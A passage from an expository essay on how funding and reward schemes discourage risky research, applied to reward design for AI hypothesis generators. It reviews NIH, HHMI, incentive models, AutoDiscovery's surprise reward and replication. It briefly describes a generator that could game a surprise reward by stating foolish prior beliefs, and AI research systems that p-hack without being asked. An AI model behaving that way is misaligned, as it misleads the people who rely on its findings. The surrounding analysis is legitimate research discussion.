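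Capecchi wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had not had strong data in time. He succeeded and got another grant, but two solid results on the safe projects would probably have earned him one too. He had risked his funding for a breakthrough that brought him little more from the funder than ordinary good work would have.

### The penalty for risk in grant renewals

In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) tested whether NIH renews risky research less often. They studied the R01, the standard grant that academic biomedical scientists use to fund their laboratories. When an R01 runs out after a few years, the scientist can apply to renew it, and a panel of experts scores the application. The study covers 103,164 funding periods between 1980 and 2015, of which 45% led to a renewal.

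Nobody recorded how risky each project looked in advance. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore inferred risk from the papers that each funding period produced, in four ways:

- *Extreme outcomes* is the gap in citation rank between the period's most cited and least cited papers.
- *Disruption* is how far the period's most disruptive paper displaced the work it built on, the quality that Wu measured in economics papers.
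- *Pivoting* is the share of pairs of subject terms that the scientist had not used in the previous five years.
- *Standing out* is the share of pairs that appear in no other grant funded through the same panel and institute that year.

They adjusted for the scientist's age, gender, degree, past citations and past NIH funding, for the institution's NIH funding, and for the year, grant length and review panel. The table shows how much less often NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants than the safest tenth. For disruption, the tenths are of all biomedical papers published that year. The last column also adjusts for the number of papers and the standing of the journals they appeared in.

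| Measure of risk | Gap in renewal rate | Gap after adjusting for papers |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | 9.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Disruption | 11.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Pivoting | 6.9 points | 9.2 points |
| Standing out | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |

Neither column is clearly right. Panels reward good papers, and better scientists may take more or fewer risks, so there is a reason to adjust for the number and quality of a scientist's papers. But a risky project that fails also leads to fewer and weaker papers, so the adjustment removes part of the penalty the study is meant to measure.

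Another weakness of the extreme-outcomes measure is that it makes scientists whose papers are all highly cited look safe, because the gap between their best and worst papers is small. Some of the 9.5 points may therefore be a reward for consistent excellence, which would help explain why the 9.5-point gap halves after the adjustment. The pivoting measure doesn't have this problem, and the penalty for pivoting grows after the adjustment.

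New and early-career scientists face a larger penalty. The penalty for extreme outcomes is about a third larger for scientists on their first R01 grant and about two thirds larger for those within ten years of finishing their training. Members of the National Academy of Sciences seem to face no penalty for standing out, although there are few of them and their advantage on the other measures is uncertain. The penalty for pivoting is more than 50% larger in research of above-average novelty.

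Novel grants, whose papers used recently invented combinations of subject terms, were renewed more often, by about as much as risky grants were renewed less often. This is a reason for caution about the citation studies discussed earlier, which had to use novelty as a stand-in for risk.

A penalty for risk could still be good policy if risky projects were worse on average. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the penalty is too large. If panels held risky and safe grants to the same standard, the ones they renewed should do about equally well. But among renewed grants, papers from the riskier ones are cited more in patents, and papers from the most disruptive tenth received about twice as many patent citations as those from the middle of the range.

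This argument is weaker than it looks because it compares averages, and a few enormous successes can raise the average of risky grants even if those that barely passed were poor. For extreme outcomes, part of the link is also automatic, since one famous paper both widens the gap between best and worst and attracts patent citations. The link disappears after adjusting for papers.

Azoulay (2023), in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, names two other limits of these data. Nobody has checked the four measures against experts' judgments of risk, and the records don't distinguish a scientist whom NIH turned down from one who never applied. The study also leaves out grants that produced no papers, which are the clearest failures. Azoulay and Greenblatt call their results robust associations and don't claim to have shown causation. Still, four quite different measures show the same pattern,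 which is fairly good evidence that NIH's renewal system is harder on risky research.

### How far renewal resembles an outcome reward

Funding renewal works somewhat like a training update. A laboratory does some research, a panel reviews the results, and its decision makes further research of that kind more or less likely. Like a confirmation reward, renewal is also the same size for a triumph as for a respectable set of papers.

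The comparison fails because the panel also judges the promise of a plan for the next few years. In an experiment with mock reviews, *Peer review* (2022) found that a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did. Agencies also tend to average those scores. According to *Choose Your Moments*, this works against novel ideas because they seldom get high marks from everyone. So some of the NIH penalty probably comes from reviewers' dislike of risky plans and would disappear under a reward based only on results.

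Scientists can also anticipate the renewal decision, so one who expects a strict panel may choose a safe project at the outset or never ask NIH to fund the risky one. A generator's ideas can become safer without such foresight, because training changes the generator after each round of scores. The NIH figures therefore support the general worry about drift, but we can't use them to estimate how large the drift would be in a trained generator.

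### Scientists who could afford to fail

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, pays biomedical scientists on very different terms from NIH. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared its investigators with scientists who depended on NIH funding.

| | NIH R01 grant | Howard Hughes appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Usual length | 3 years | 5 years |
| What it funds | A specified project | The scientist, who can change direction |
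| First review | As strict as later ones | Lenient |
| After a refusal | Funding ends | Funding continues for two years |

Hughes investigators typically publish more than 25 papers in five years but submit only the best five for review, so weak papers do them little harm. The data also reflect the leniency of the first review. How much an investigator had published made no clear difference to whether they were reappointed at the first review, but it did at the second.

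The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields, who still had to win grants elsewhere. Since Hughes investigators already had better records when appointed, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners who resembled them, and dropped 49 scientists who had no good match in the other group.

The team's preferred analysis compares each scientist's output before and after the appointment. By this comparison, the programme led Hughes investigators to publish 39% more papers overall and 97% more papers in the top 1% by citations. The team also counted *hits*, papers that ranked higher than anything the scientist had published before the appointment, and *flops*, papers that ranked lower than all of that earlier work. The preferred method doesn't work for hits and flops, so the next table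 uses simpler comparisons for all four outcomes.

| Hughes investigators compared with | All papers | Top 1% papers | Hits | Flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prize winners, unweighted | +52% | +162% | +49% | +41% |
| Prize winners, both groups weighted to match | +26% | +94% | +35% | +31% |
| Prize winners weighted to resemble Hughes investigators | +25% | +126% | +43% | +37% |

Azoulay and colleagues rely heavily on the flops, because a programme that merely picked the best scientists should not produce more failures. But someone who publishes more papers will have more flops even without taking more risks. In the weighted comparisons, flops rose only slightly faster than papers, and in the unweighted one they rose more slowly. There is strong evidence that Hughes investigators produced more outstanding work, but only thin evidence that a larger share of their work failed. Neither count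 would include abandoned projects.

There is better evidence that the Hughes-funded scientists changed what they worked on. They reused fewer of the subject terms from their earlier papers, their topics were newer, and a wider range of journals cited their work. When they applied for NIH grants, the panels gave their applications worse scores than those of the prize winners. Their plans may have been bolder, or they may have spent less time on their applications because they already had Hughes money.

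The main problem with the comparison is selection. The institute's judges look for scientists who are about to do something remarkable, and they may see signs of it that don't appear in any publication record. Hughes investigators also get generous budgets, and per dollar they published no more than NIH-funded scientists. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and points out that the programme serves a narrow elite. The timing counts against selection being the whole explanation. The two groups' output stayed close for about three years after the appointments and separated only after four or five. If the judges had simply picked people whose best work was about to appear, the gap should have opened sooner.

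Whatever caused the delay, a funder who compared the groups at the end of a three-year grant would have found no difference. Azoulay has since proposed that NIH extend randomly chosen grants by one to five years, which would measure the effect of a longer horizon without the selection problem.

### Paying for late success

The Hughes terms closely match a theory by one of the study's authors. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asks how an employer should pay someone to try new methods. In his model, the worker chooses in each of two periods between a conventional method, whose chance of success everyone knows, and a new one, whose chance nobody knows. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success is evidence that it is better than the conventional one.

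Suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time. The new method is equally likely to have an 80% success rate or to never work, so its chance of success on the first try is 40%. A worker who explores tries the new method first, keeps it if it succeeds, and goes back to the conventional method if it fails. The table gives the worker's expected number of paid successes under three pay schemes, based on these invented numbers.

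| Pay scheme | Conventional method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for every success | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Paid for every success, dismissed after an early failure | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Paid only for success in the second period | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Exploring is worth slightly more in total, because 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02. The threat of dismissal makes it the worse choice, since a worker who is dismissed after failing early never gets to use what they learned. Paying only for late success makes exploring much more attractive. It also discourages idling in the first period, because a worker who idles learns nothing and has only a 50% chance of success later.

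An early success is weak evidence that the worker played safe, and an early failure is weak evidence of exploration, so Manso concludes that the best pay for innovation tolerates early failure, and sometimes even rewards it, while paying well for later success. Someone who fails and then succeeds should earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails. In the full model, dismissal discourages both exploration and idleness, so the best policy depends on whether lost exploration or idleness is the bigger danger.

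Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory, where people ran a simulated lemonade stand and could either adjust a given strategy or look for a better one. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of those whose pay scheme tolerated early failure finished with the stand in the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those on ordinary pay for performance. Because the experiment was controlled, it avoids the selection problem of the Hughes study, but running a lemonade stand is very different from a research career.

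An update that makes a kind of idea less probable after its first failure is the closest a generator comes to being dismissed. A developer could follow Manso's advice by letting the system pursue a line of research through several experiments and rewarding only the final result. This is an inference from Manso's model, which is about paid workers. But a single late reward gives the training little information about which earlier steps helped.

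### Why a failure is hard to interpret

The employer in Manso's model wants exploration and designs the pay to get it. Scientists largely set their own rewards through hiring, prizes and prestige, but they don't design those rewards to encourage exploration. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, argue that this is because the scientific community sees what a scientist publishes but can't see how hard the scientist worked or how risky the project was.

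In the model, each scientist chooses a level of risk *r* and a level of effort *e*, both between 0 and 1. Effort is unpleasant, and risk costs nothing in itself. In the main example,

chance of a publishable result = *e*(1 − *r*),

average value of a published result = *r*.

Riskier projects fail more often but are worth more when they succeed. Multiplying the chance of success by the value of a success gives the average scientific output, *e* × *r*(1 − *r*). This peaks at 0.25, with full effort and *r* = 0.5.

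If the community could see effort, it could pay everyone who worked hard the same salary whether or not their project succeeded. Scientists would then lose no pay by taking a risk, so they would choose *r* = 0.5. Gross and Bergstrom show that this holds even if the community can't see how much risk they take.

When effort is hidden, a flat salary would let scientists do nothing, so the community has to pay more for a publishable result than for a failure. But a project can fail because the scientist made too little effort or because the project was risky. Someone who works at full effort on a project with *r* = 0.5 fails half the time, and so does someone who works at 62.5% effort on a much safer project with *r* = 0.2, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Any penalty for failing that gets the second person to work harder also gives the first person a reason to choose a safer project.

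The community could make up for this by offering very large rewards for major discoveries. In the example, a planner who cared mostly about scientific progress would do so and would get the full output of 0.25. But most scientists would then earn very little from any given project, and they dislike an uncertain income. The reward scheme that leaves scientists best off gives an output of only about 0.203, nearly a fifth lower.

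Gross and Bergstrom prove that scientists take too little risk when effort affects only the chance of publishing. For the case where effort also affects the value of the result, they give a numerical example with the same outcome but no general proof. The model also treats all scientists as identical and gives each a single project, whereas a real scientist can combine risky projects with safe ones. It does explain why funders often ask for bold proposals but require evidence of past output, which may be the best they can do when output is all they can check.

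### What carries over to a generator

Gross and Bergstrom wrote about people, so applying their model to an AI system requires inference. The most important part, the fear of losing a livelihood, does not carry over. The example assumes that satisfaction grows with the square root of pay, so four times the pay is only twice as good. If scientists with these preferences earned exactly the value of their results, they would choose *r* = 1/3 and produce 0.222. A generator that maximises its average reward does not have these preferences, so under the same reward it would choose *r* = 0.5 and produce 0.25.

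A developer can easily restore the preference by accident. If the reward were the square root of an idea's value, the generator would choose *r* = 1/3 just as the scientist does, but because of the scoring rather than personal caution. Any scale that compresses large successes pushes in this direction, including the capped scores and the division by the standard deviation discussed earlier.

Hidden effort is a smaller problem for a developer than for a scientific community, because computers can log every experiment, the time it took and the error that stopped it. In the model, failure needs to be punished only when effort is hidden, so a developer could in principle stop punishing it.

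Failure is still ambiguous, however. Logs can show whether a test crashed or finished, but they are much less help in distinguishing a good gamble that happened to fail from a bad idea.

One response is to reward a properly run test whatever its result. Some journals do something similar with *Registered Reports*, in which they accept a study for publication before anyone knows the outcome. Gross and Bergstrom expect this to protect scientists who get null results but warn that reviewers may reject designs based on unpopular beliefs. Equal rewards work in the model because the community can insist on a particular level of risk and effort. But giving a generator the same reward for every well-run test would not favor good hypotheses over pointless ones, so the developer would still have to reward the value of what the test found.

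### When selection favours risk

All of the explanations so far depend on what scientists choose to do. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) instead simulates laboratories that never change their approach. Successful laboratories train students who found similar ones. This is arguably closer to how training changes a generator, since the generator doesn't choose to become safer either.

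The simulation starts with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be safe or risky. In every round, each laboratory attempts a project:

- A safe laboratory succeeds with probability 0.8 and earns 1 unit of credit.
- A risky laboratory has its own fixed chance of success, which O'Connor draws at random so that low chances are common. A success earns much more, between 2 and 20 units.

The simulation then picks a random sample of laboratories and closes the oldest. It picks a second sample, and the laboratory in it with the most accumulated credit founds a new one. O'Connor ran the simulation 1,000 times for each setting, with 1,000 rounds per run.

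In the main setting, a risky laboratory succeeds with probability 0.2*x*² − 0.02, or 0 if that is negative, where *x* is a random number between 0 and 1. About a third of risky laboratories therefore never succeed, the best succeed 18% of the time, and the average is 5%. These odds happen to be nearly the same as those in the earlier comparison of a safe idea (0.8) with a bold one (0.05), so the average payoffs are again equal when a risky success is worth about 16.

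Risky laboratories did well long before that point. When a success was worth 10, their average payoff was 0.5 per round, against 0.8 for safe laboratories, yet the two types took over the community equally often. When a success was worth 16, the risky type took over every time.

This happens because the highest earners reproduce most, whatever the average laboratory earns. With a success worth 10, a risky laboratory earns more than a safe one in the long run if its chance of success is above 8%. About 29% of risky laboratories meet that condition. The other 71% do badly, but they would not have reproduced much anyway. The best risky laboratories earn 1.8 per round, more than twice what any safe laboratory can expect.

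Stronger competition favors risky laboratories further, because the larger the sample, the more likely it is that an unusually good risky laboratory wins. At the start, about 15% of all laboratories are risky and out-earn the safe ones. Ignoring luck and differences in age, a sample of two has roughly a 27% chance of including at least one of these, and a sample of ten has roughly a 79% chance. O'Connor's simulations confirm the pattern, which contradicts the plausible view that fierce competition for jobs makes science more cautious.

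O'Connor is careful not to overstate this result. The model leaves out the fact that young scientists often have to publish something within a few years to get a job. Competition could make individuals more cautious while selection favours the few who gamble and win. The model shows that the second effect is possible, but not how strong it is in real science.

O'Connor's result depends on communities copying only the winner of each sample. Training for average reward instead makes every above-average idea more probable, including hundreds of small safe successes. The evolutionary search that Si and colleagues ran is closer to O'Connor's setup, because it built new ideas from the best earlier ones.

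### Whether a bold success can be passed on

O'Connor then changes one assumption, making success harder to pass on in risky science than in safe science. The student of someone who builds standard economic models can build more of them, but Einstein's students could not repeat his success. So a new risky laboratory now inherits its parent's chance of success only with some probability, and otherwise draws a new one at random. Safe laboratories always pass on their 0.8 chance of success.

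When a risky success was worth 7, risky laboratories flourished if their success rate was fully heritable, and safe ones dominated if it was not. With heritability, a risky laboratory that succeeds 18% of the time founds others that do the same, so risky science gradually becomes less risky. Without it, the laboratory's students succeed only 5% of the time on average, and the line usually dies out. Risky science can still succeed without heritability, but it needs a larger payoff. The even contest at a payoff of 10 came from simulations with no heritability.

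It is similarly unclear whether a generator would learn anything reusable from one bold success. Suppose a generator had proposed the infection hypothesis in 1982 and received a large reward. The update would make it more likely to propose that hypothesis again, which is useless once everyone knows it. It would also become more likely to propose similar ideas, such as infections as causes of other chronic diseases, but that would help only if some of those diseases really are infectious. The most valuable lesson might be to take seriously an observation that specialists dismiss, but a single reward doesn't show which feature of the idea deserved the credit.

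The famotidine comparison is much easier to learn from. The next acid-reducing drug will probably work about as well as the last, so a generator that learned to propose such trials would keep succeeding. Even if the two hypotheses earned the same average reward, the safe one would give training a more reliable pattern to reinforce.

A generator's success with a bold hypothesis is also weaker evidence of skill than a laboratory's accumulated credit in O'Connor's model. In that model, each laboratory attempts many projects with the same chance of success, so a laboratory with a lot of credit is probably good and not merely lucky. A generator's bold hypothesis usually gets one test. If it succeeds, we can't tell whether the generator's approach was productive or just lucky, and training will reinforce that approach either way.

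Heritability can be high when a task stays the same. In Si and colleagues' pretraining task, every round began with the same program, so any change that worked once, bold or safe, would keep working, and the generator could have repeated it until training ended. This makes the task a poor guide to open-ended science, where a discovery counts only once and the generator must then find a different one.

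## Rewarding surprise instead of confirmation

A confirmation reward depends only on whether a hypothesis passes its test, so the most predictable hypotheses earn the most. A developer could instead reward *Bayesian surprise*, which is how much the result changes what people, or a model, believe. Refuting something that nearly everyone believed can then earn as much as confirming something that almost nobody did. A trial showing that famotidine heals ulcers better than no treatment would earn close to nothing.

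### How much a test can be expected to teach

Suppose a test settles for certain whether a hypothesis is true. If the result had probability p beforehand, its surprise is log₂(1/p) bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss. Nobody knows the result in advance, so the average reward depends on both possible results, weighted by their probabilities. This average is the *expected information* of the test:

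p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p)).

| Prior probability | Bits if supported | Bits if refuted | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

Truisms earn little under this measure. A claim with a prior probability of 0.999 would earn about 0.01 bits on average. Long shots also earn little on average, because they nearly always fail, which surprises nobody. The expected reward is highest for a hypothesis that is about as likely to be true as false.

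In the earlier comparison, the safe idea had a 0.8 chance of success and the bold idea 0.05. A confirmation reward favours the safe idea by 16 to 1, and a reward for expected information still favours it by about 2.5 to 1. Rewarding expected information also reduces, but does not remove, the incentive to claim less. With the invented 1982 probabilities, the claim that a particular bacterium lives in most ulcer patients' stomachs (0.5) would earn 1 bit. The full infection hypothesis (0.12) would earn 0.53 bits if the test showed only whether all of it was true.

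To favour the bold idea, the developer has to include importance in the reward. Multiplying expected information by the payoffs of 1 and 20 gives 0.72 for the safe idea and 5.7 for the bold one. But this can favour grandiose claims too strongly. A claim with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true and a payoff of 1,000 would earn 11.4, even though its average payoff is the same as the bold idea's. Somebody also has to judge importance before the test, so the reward again depends on judged promise.

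Using expected information to choose experiments is less controversial once the hypotheses exist. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose candidate models of an unknown system and used Bayesian methods to choose experiments that would tell the candidates apart. On four benchmarks, their method predicted results more accurately than language-model agents that chose experiments without such a calculation.

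### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

The best-known system built on this idea is *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle. It gives language-model agents a dataset and a description of it, but no research question. The agents propose an analysis, state a hypothesis that predicts its outcome, write and run the code, and review the result.

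To measure belief, the system asks a model whether the hypothesis is true, 30 times in the case of GPT-4o, since its answers vary. The system then asks another 30 times with the test results in the prompt. If the model says yes k times before and m times after, the system represents its beliefs by two Beta distributions, which are curves showing how plausible each probability from 0 to 1 is:

before: Beta(1 + k, 31 − k)

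after: Beta(1 + k + m, 61 − k − m).

The second curve includes the earlier answers because new evidence tends to override GPT-4o's prior belief. In one check, its belief that health strongly predicts lifespan started at 0.96, then dropped to 0.51 when the model received 25 facts for the claim and 25 against. Combining both sets of answers gave a more reasonable 0.74.

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two curves, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A finding counts as a surprise only if the average belief also crosses 0.5. The table shows three invented cases.

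| | Yes before | Yes after | Belief before | Belief after | Divergence | Counts as a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted expectation | 24 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 7.6 | Yes |
| Confirmed long shot | 6 | 27 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 7.6 | Yes |
| Confirmed expectation | 24 | 30 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1.5 | No |

The divergences use natural logarithms and compare whole curves, so they aren't comparable with the bits in the previous table.

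In the original version, the search reward was 1 for a surprise and 0 for anything else, so a belief that slipped from 0.52 to 0.48 received the same reward as one that fell sharply. The search builds a tree in which new hypotheses develop from earlier ones. It favours branches that have produced many surprises, but also gives some weight to branches it has rarely visited.

In February 2026 the team revised the method. The model now chooses among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because yes-or-no answers exaggerated moderate beliefs. The reward now grows with the change in average belief, because many informative results had fallen just short of the old threshold.

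AutoDiscovery uses surprise to guide a search and never changes the model's parameters, so it can't show whether a generator *trained* on surprise would avoid drift.

### What the search found

Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than four simpler searches, and it found the most on 17 datasets. All the searches used the same reward, so these figures are evidence for the tree search, not for rewarding surprise. With o4-mini, a reasoning model, the system lost its advantage over a search that always followed the best branch.

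To compare rewards, the team ran the search with Bayesian surprise and with three alternatives, each based on asking a model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Three people then rated each of more than 500 hypotheses. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
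|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked about surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked about interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked about usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

About two thirds of the findings that surprised the model also surprised people, a far larger share than under any other reward. The raters, whom the paper calls domain experts, were online recruits with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject, and many knew little about the relevant dataset. They typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Among raters who said they knew the dataset well, the share was similar, at 0.62.

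The other two columns hardly differ between rewards. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. The ratings could also mean that rewarding surprise produces more surprises but no more important ones.

There is some evidence that the method discounts established findings. When Paulson, Stanton and Reitz applied AutoDiscovery to cancer data in *Revealing What Was Missed*, it reproduced known results, such as the higher frequency of BRAF mutations in younger melanoma patients, and classed them as unsurprising.

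### Surprised through ignorance

A finding can surprise a model even if specialists have known it for years. A model with less knowledge can be surprised more often, so a high score may reflect a poor grasp of the literature. Agarwal and colleagues suggest giving the model access to published papers before measuring its belief.

The original system also asked the model for each prior belief without showing it earlier findings, so a result could count as surprising even if earlier results had made it obvious. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its belief. The number of surprises fell by about 37%. Human experts agreed that earlier findings were informative about 13 of 44 supposed surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

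Basing the reward on these updated beliefs made no difference by itself to the number of real surprises. The system was still choosing from much the same pool of ideas. Changing which hypotheses it tested did help. It discarded near-duplicates and hypotheses to which earlier results were already highly relevant, then chose the remaining ones least like those it had tested before. Together these changes produced 30.6% more surprises, counted against updated beliefs, and about half of that gain came from removing duplicates.

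Training would add a problem that a search doesn't have, because a model that both stated the beliefs and earned the reward could learn to state foolish beliefs beforehand and correct them afterwards. A developer could prevent this by taking the beliefs from a separate model that the reward doesn't train, as long as that model still sees earlier results.

The measure also relies on models revising their beliefs when the evidence warrants it. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, examined failed investigations by an agent using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and found that in roughly a quarter of them, the agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis. GPT-4o had the opposite fault in the lifespan check. Yu and colleagues warn that "belief change alone is not necessarily progress", and their system also gives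 weight to the new questions a result raises.

### Why surprising results are more often false

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test detects a true effect 80% of the time (its *power*) and, when there is no effect, reports one 5% of the time. Of 1,000 hypotheses with a prior probability of 0.5, 500 are true. The test is positive for 400 of these and for 25 of the 500 false ones, so a positive result is correct 94% of the time.

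If the prior probability is 0.05, only 50 of the 1,000 hypotheses are true. On average, 40 of them test positive, but so do 47.5 of the 950 false ones. A positive result is now correct only 46% of the time, so most apparent breakthroughs are errors. The test's expected information is 0.12 bits, compared with 0.29 for a perfect test.

Refuted expectations can be even less reliable. Of 1,000 hypotheses with a prior probability of 0.95, the test misses 190 of the 950 true ones and correctly rejects 47.5 of the 50 false ones, so only 20% of its negative results are correct. This matters for AutoDiscovery because more of its surprises were refuted expectations than confirmed unlikely hypotheses, and some of its datasets are small. One Alzheimer's analysis tested for complicated interactions using only 80 brain donors, and finding no effect in so few people is weak evidence that none exists.

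AutoDiscovery's belief rule doesn't correct for this. Suppose 29 of the model's 30 answers are yes before a test and none are afterwards. Its average belief falls from 0.94 to 0.48, which counts as a surprise. If the test has 80% power, one negative result should have lowered that belief only to about 0.76.

Curious agents have a similar problem with noise. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent rewarded for whatever it fails to predict keeps returning to random noise. Bayesian surprise avoids the simplest version, because television static doesn't change anyone's belief about a hypothesis. But a chance pattern in a dataset does change beliefs, and testing 500 false hypotheses at a 5% false positive rate would produce about 25 positive results. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*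 (2025) recommends procedures that adjust the standard of evidence as tests accumulate, to limit the share of reported findings that are false.

The 5% error rate is too low an estimate when an agent can try several analyses. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites evidence that AI research systems often try analyses until one looks significant, without being told to. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models searched for the best way to analyse experiments from which the researchers had removed any real effect. After ten rounds on the same data, the models reported false effects in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments. When they had to commit to each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%. At a 10% error rate, a positive result for a hypothesis with a prior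 probability of 0.05 would be correct only 30% of the time.

*StatefulDiscovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) compared AutoDiscovery with other systems on 40 datasets. A language model scored each claim from 1 to 5 for support (how well the evidence backed it) and for value (how much it added to a basic analysis). AutoDiscovery's claims scored slightly higher for value than those of a plain agent (2.59 against 2.47) but lower for support (3.70 against 4.22). Only 9.3% of its claims scored at least 4 on both, compared with 12.3% for the plain agent and 24.5% for Chen and colleagues' own system. The gap between AutoDiscovery and the plain agent could be due to chance, and each system could run only 40 analyses per dataset, against 500 in AutoDiscovery's own tests. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if some of the surprises were errors.

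### Replication before payment

A developer could withhold the reward until a surprising result holds up in new data. Among 1,000 hypotheses with a prior probability of 0.05, 32 of the 50 true ones would pass two independent tests, along with about 2.4 of the 950 false ones. The share of rewarded findings that are correct would rise from 46% to 93%. Only about 88 hypotheses would need a second test, but 18 true ones would go unrewarded instead of 10.

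Results that contradict a strong expectation need stricter checks. When a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.95, two negative results in a row are correct only 54% of the time. A larger second study would help more than another of the same size, because the main danger is missing an effect that exists. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents should focus on trying to disprove hypotheses instead of collecting publishable positive results.

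A generator rewarded for surprise gains little by proposing replications, since a result is less surprising the second time. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their 2026 method may discard hypotheses that are worth revisiting. The reward therefore has to require replication. Amayuelas and colleagues describe a related alternative that rewards *learning progress*, the improvement in a system's predictions. A chance pattern doesn't improve predictions of new data, so it should earn no reward in the long run. But learning progress is hard to estimate, and in one language-model system they discuss, rewarding it worked less well than rewarding prediction errors.

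The most detailed replication of an AutoDiscovery finding concerns invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer. In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues first ran the system without guidance on data from about 1,100 patients. It tested 100 hypotheses, and the researchers judged none of the positive findings clinically useful. A cancer specialist then spent about four hours writing short comments on them. Guided by those comments, the system tested 500 more hypotheses, and 13 produced a large rise in belief.

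One of the 13 was that lobular tumours show more activity in two immune checkpoint genes, which help tumours hold off the immune system, than the more common ductal tumours. Doctors had thought lobular tumours attracted little immune response, and some immunotherapy trials had excluded patients with them. In a second group of patients, activity in both genes was again higher in lobular tumours, but only slightly. For one gene, the median was 5.54 in lobular tumours and 5.48 in ductal tumours, with a p-value of 0.034. The team also found more immune cells carrying the checkpoint protein PD-1 in 12 lobular tumours than in normal breast tissue. That comparison didn't include ductal tumours, so it can't confirm the difference between the two cancers.

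This finding was less surprising to specialists, although Ai2 (2026) presents it as an unexpected signal that researchers went on to confirm. *Invasive lobular and ductal breast carcinoma differ in immune response* (2018) had already compared the two cancers using the same two patient datasets. Majumder and colleagues cite other early hints and expect some of the system's remaining surprises to be wrong. GeekWire's *AI turns up a promising finding in cancer data* reports their caution that the results don't prove immunotherapy would work. A reward that required replication would probably have gone to this finding, but surprise alone did not show that it was clinically important. The specialist made that judgment in four hours of comments.

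## Exploration bonuses for new ideas

An *exploration bonus* is extra reward for trying an idea different from those already tried. Unlike a reward for surprise, it doesn't depend on how the test turns out. It is meant to keep a generator from settling on safe ideas before learning how good the others are.

### The upper-confidence rule

The principle comes from a problem about a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler learns about a machine only by playing it, so always playing the one with the best record risks neglecting a better one. The upper-confidence rule gives every option a score and picks the highest:

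score = average payoff so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n).

Here *t* is the number of tests across all options, *n* is the number of tests of this option, and ln is the natural logarithm. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The second term is the bonus, which shrinks as the option gets more tests and its average becomes more reliable.

Suppose a research funder in 1982 had used the rule to choose between two lines of ulcer research, with these invented records:

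| Line of research | Tests | Average payoff | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reducers | 40 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 1.13 |
| Infection | 4 | 0.50 | 1.38 | 1.88 |

The rule picks infection despite its lower average because, after only four tests, the true average could be much higher. If infection kept averaging 0.50, the rule would pick it 16 more times before returning to acid reducers.

An idle option's bonus also rises slowly, because *t* keeps increasing. In principle this corrects the hot stove effect, because the rule always returns eventually to an option that had bad luck early on. But the bonus has to be scaled to the payoffs. Take the earlier bold idea, which succeeds one time in 20 with a payoff of 20, and suppose its first 20 tests all fail while 200 tests of safe ideas average 0.8. With the bonus above, the rule would not try a bold idea again until about 2,400 tests had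 been run. Multiplying the bonus by 20, to match the largest payoff, makes the rule try another bold idea immediately, but it would also lead to a great many tests of bold ideas, which may be more than a laboratory has the resources to run.

### Bonuses that fade and payments that stay

The upper-confidence bonus is larger when the funder is more uncertain about a line of research. Once the funder knows what infection research is worth, the bonus nearly disappears and the choice depends on results.

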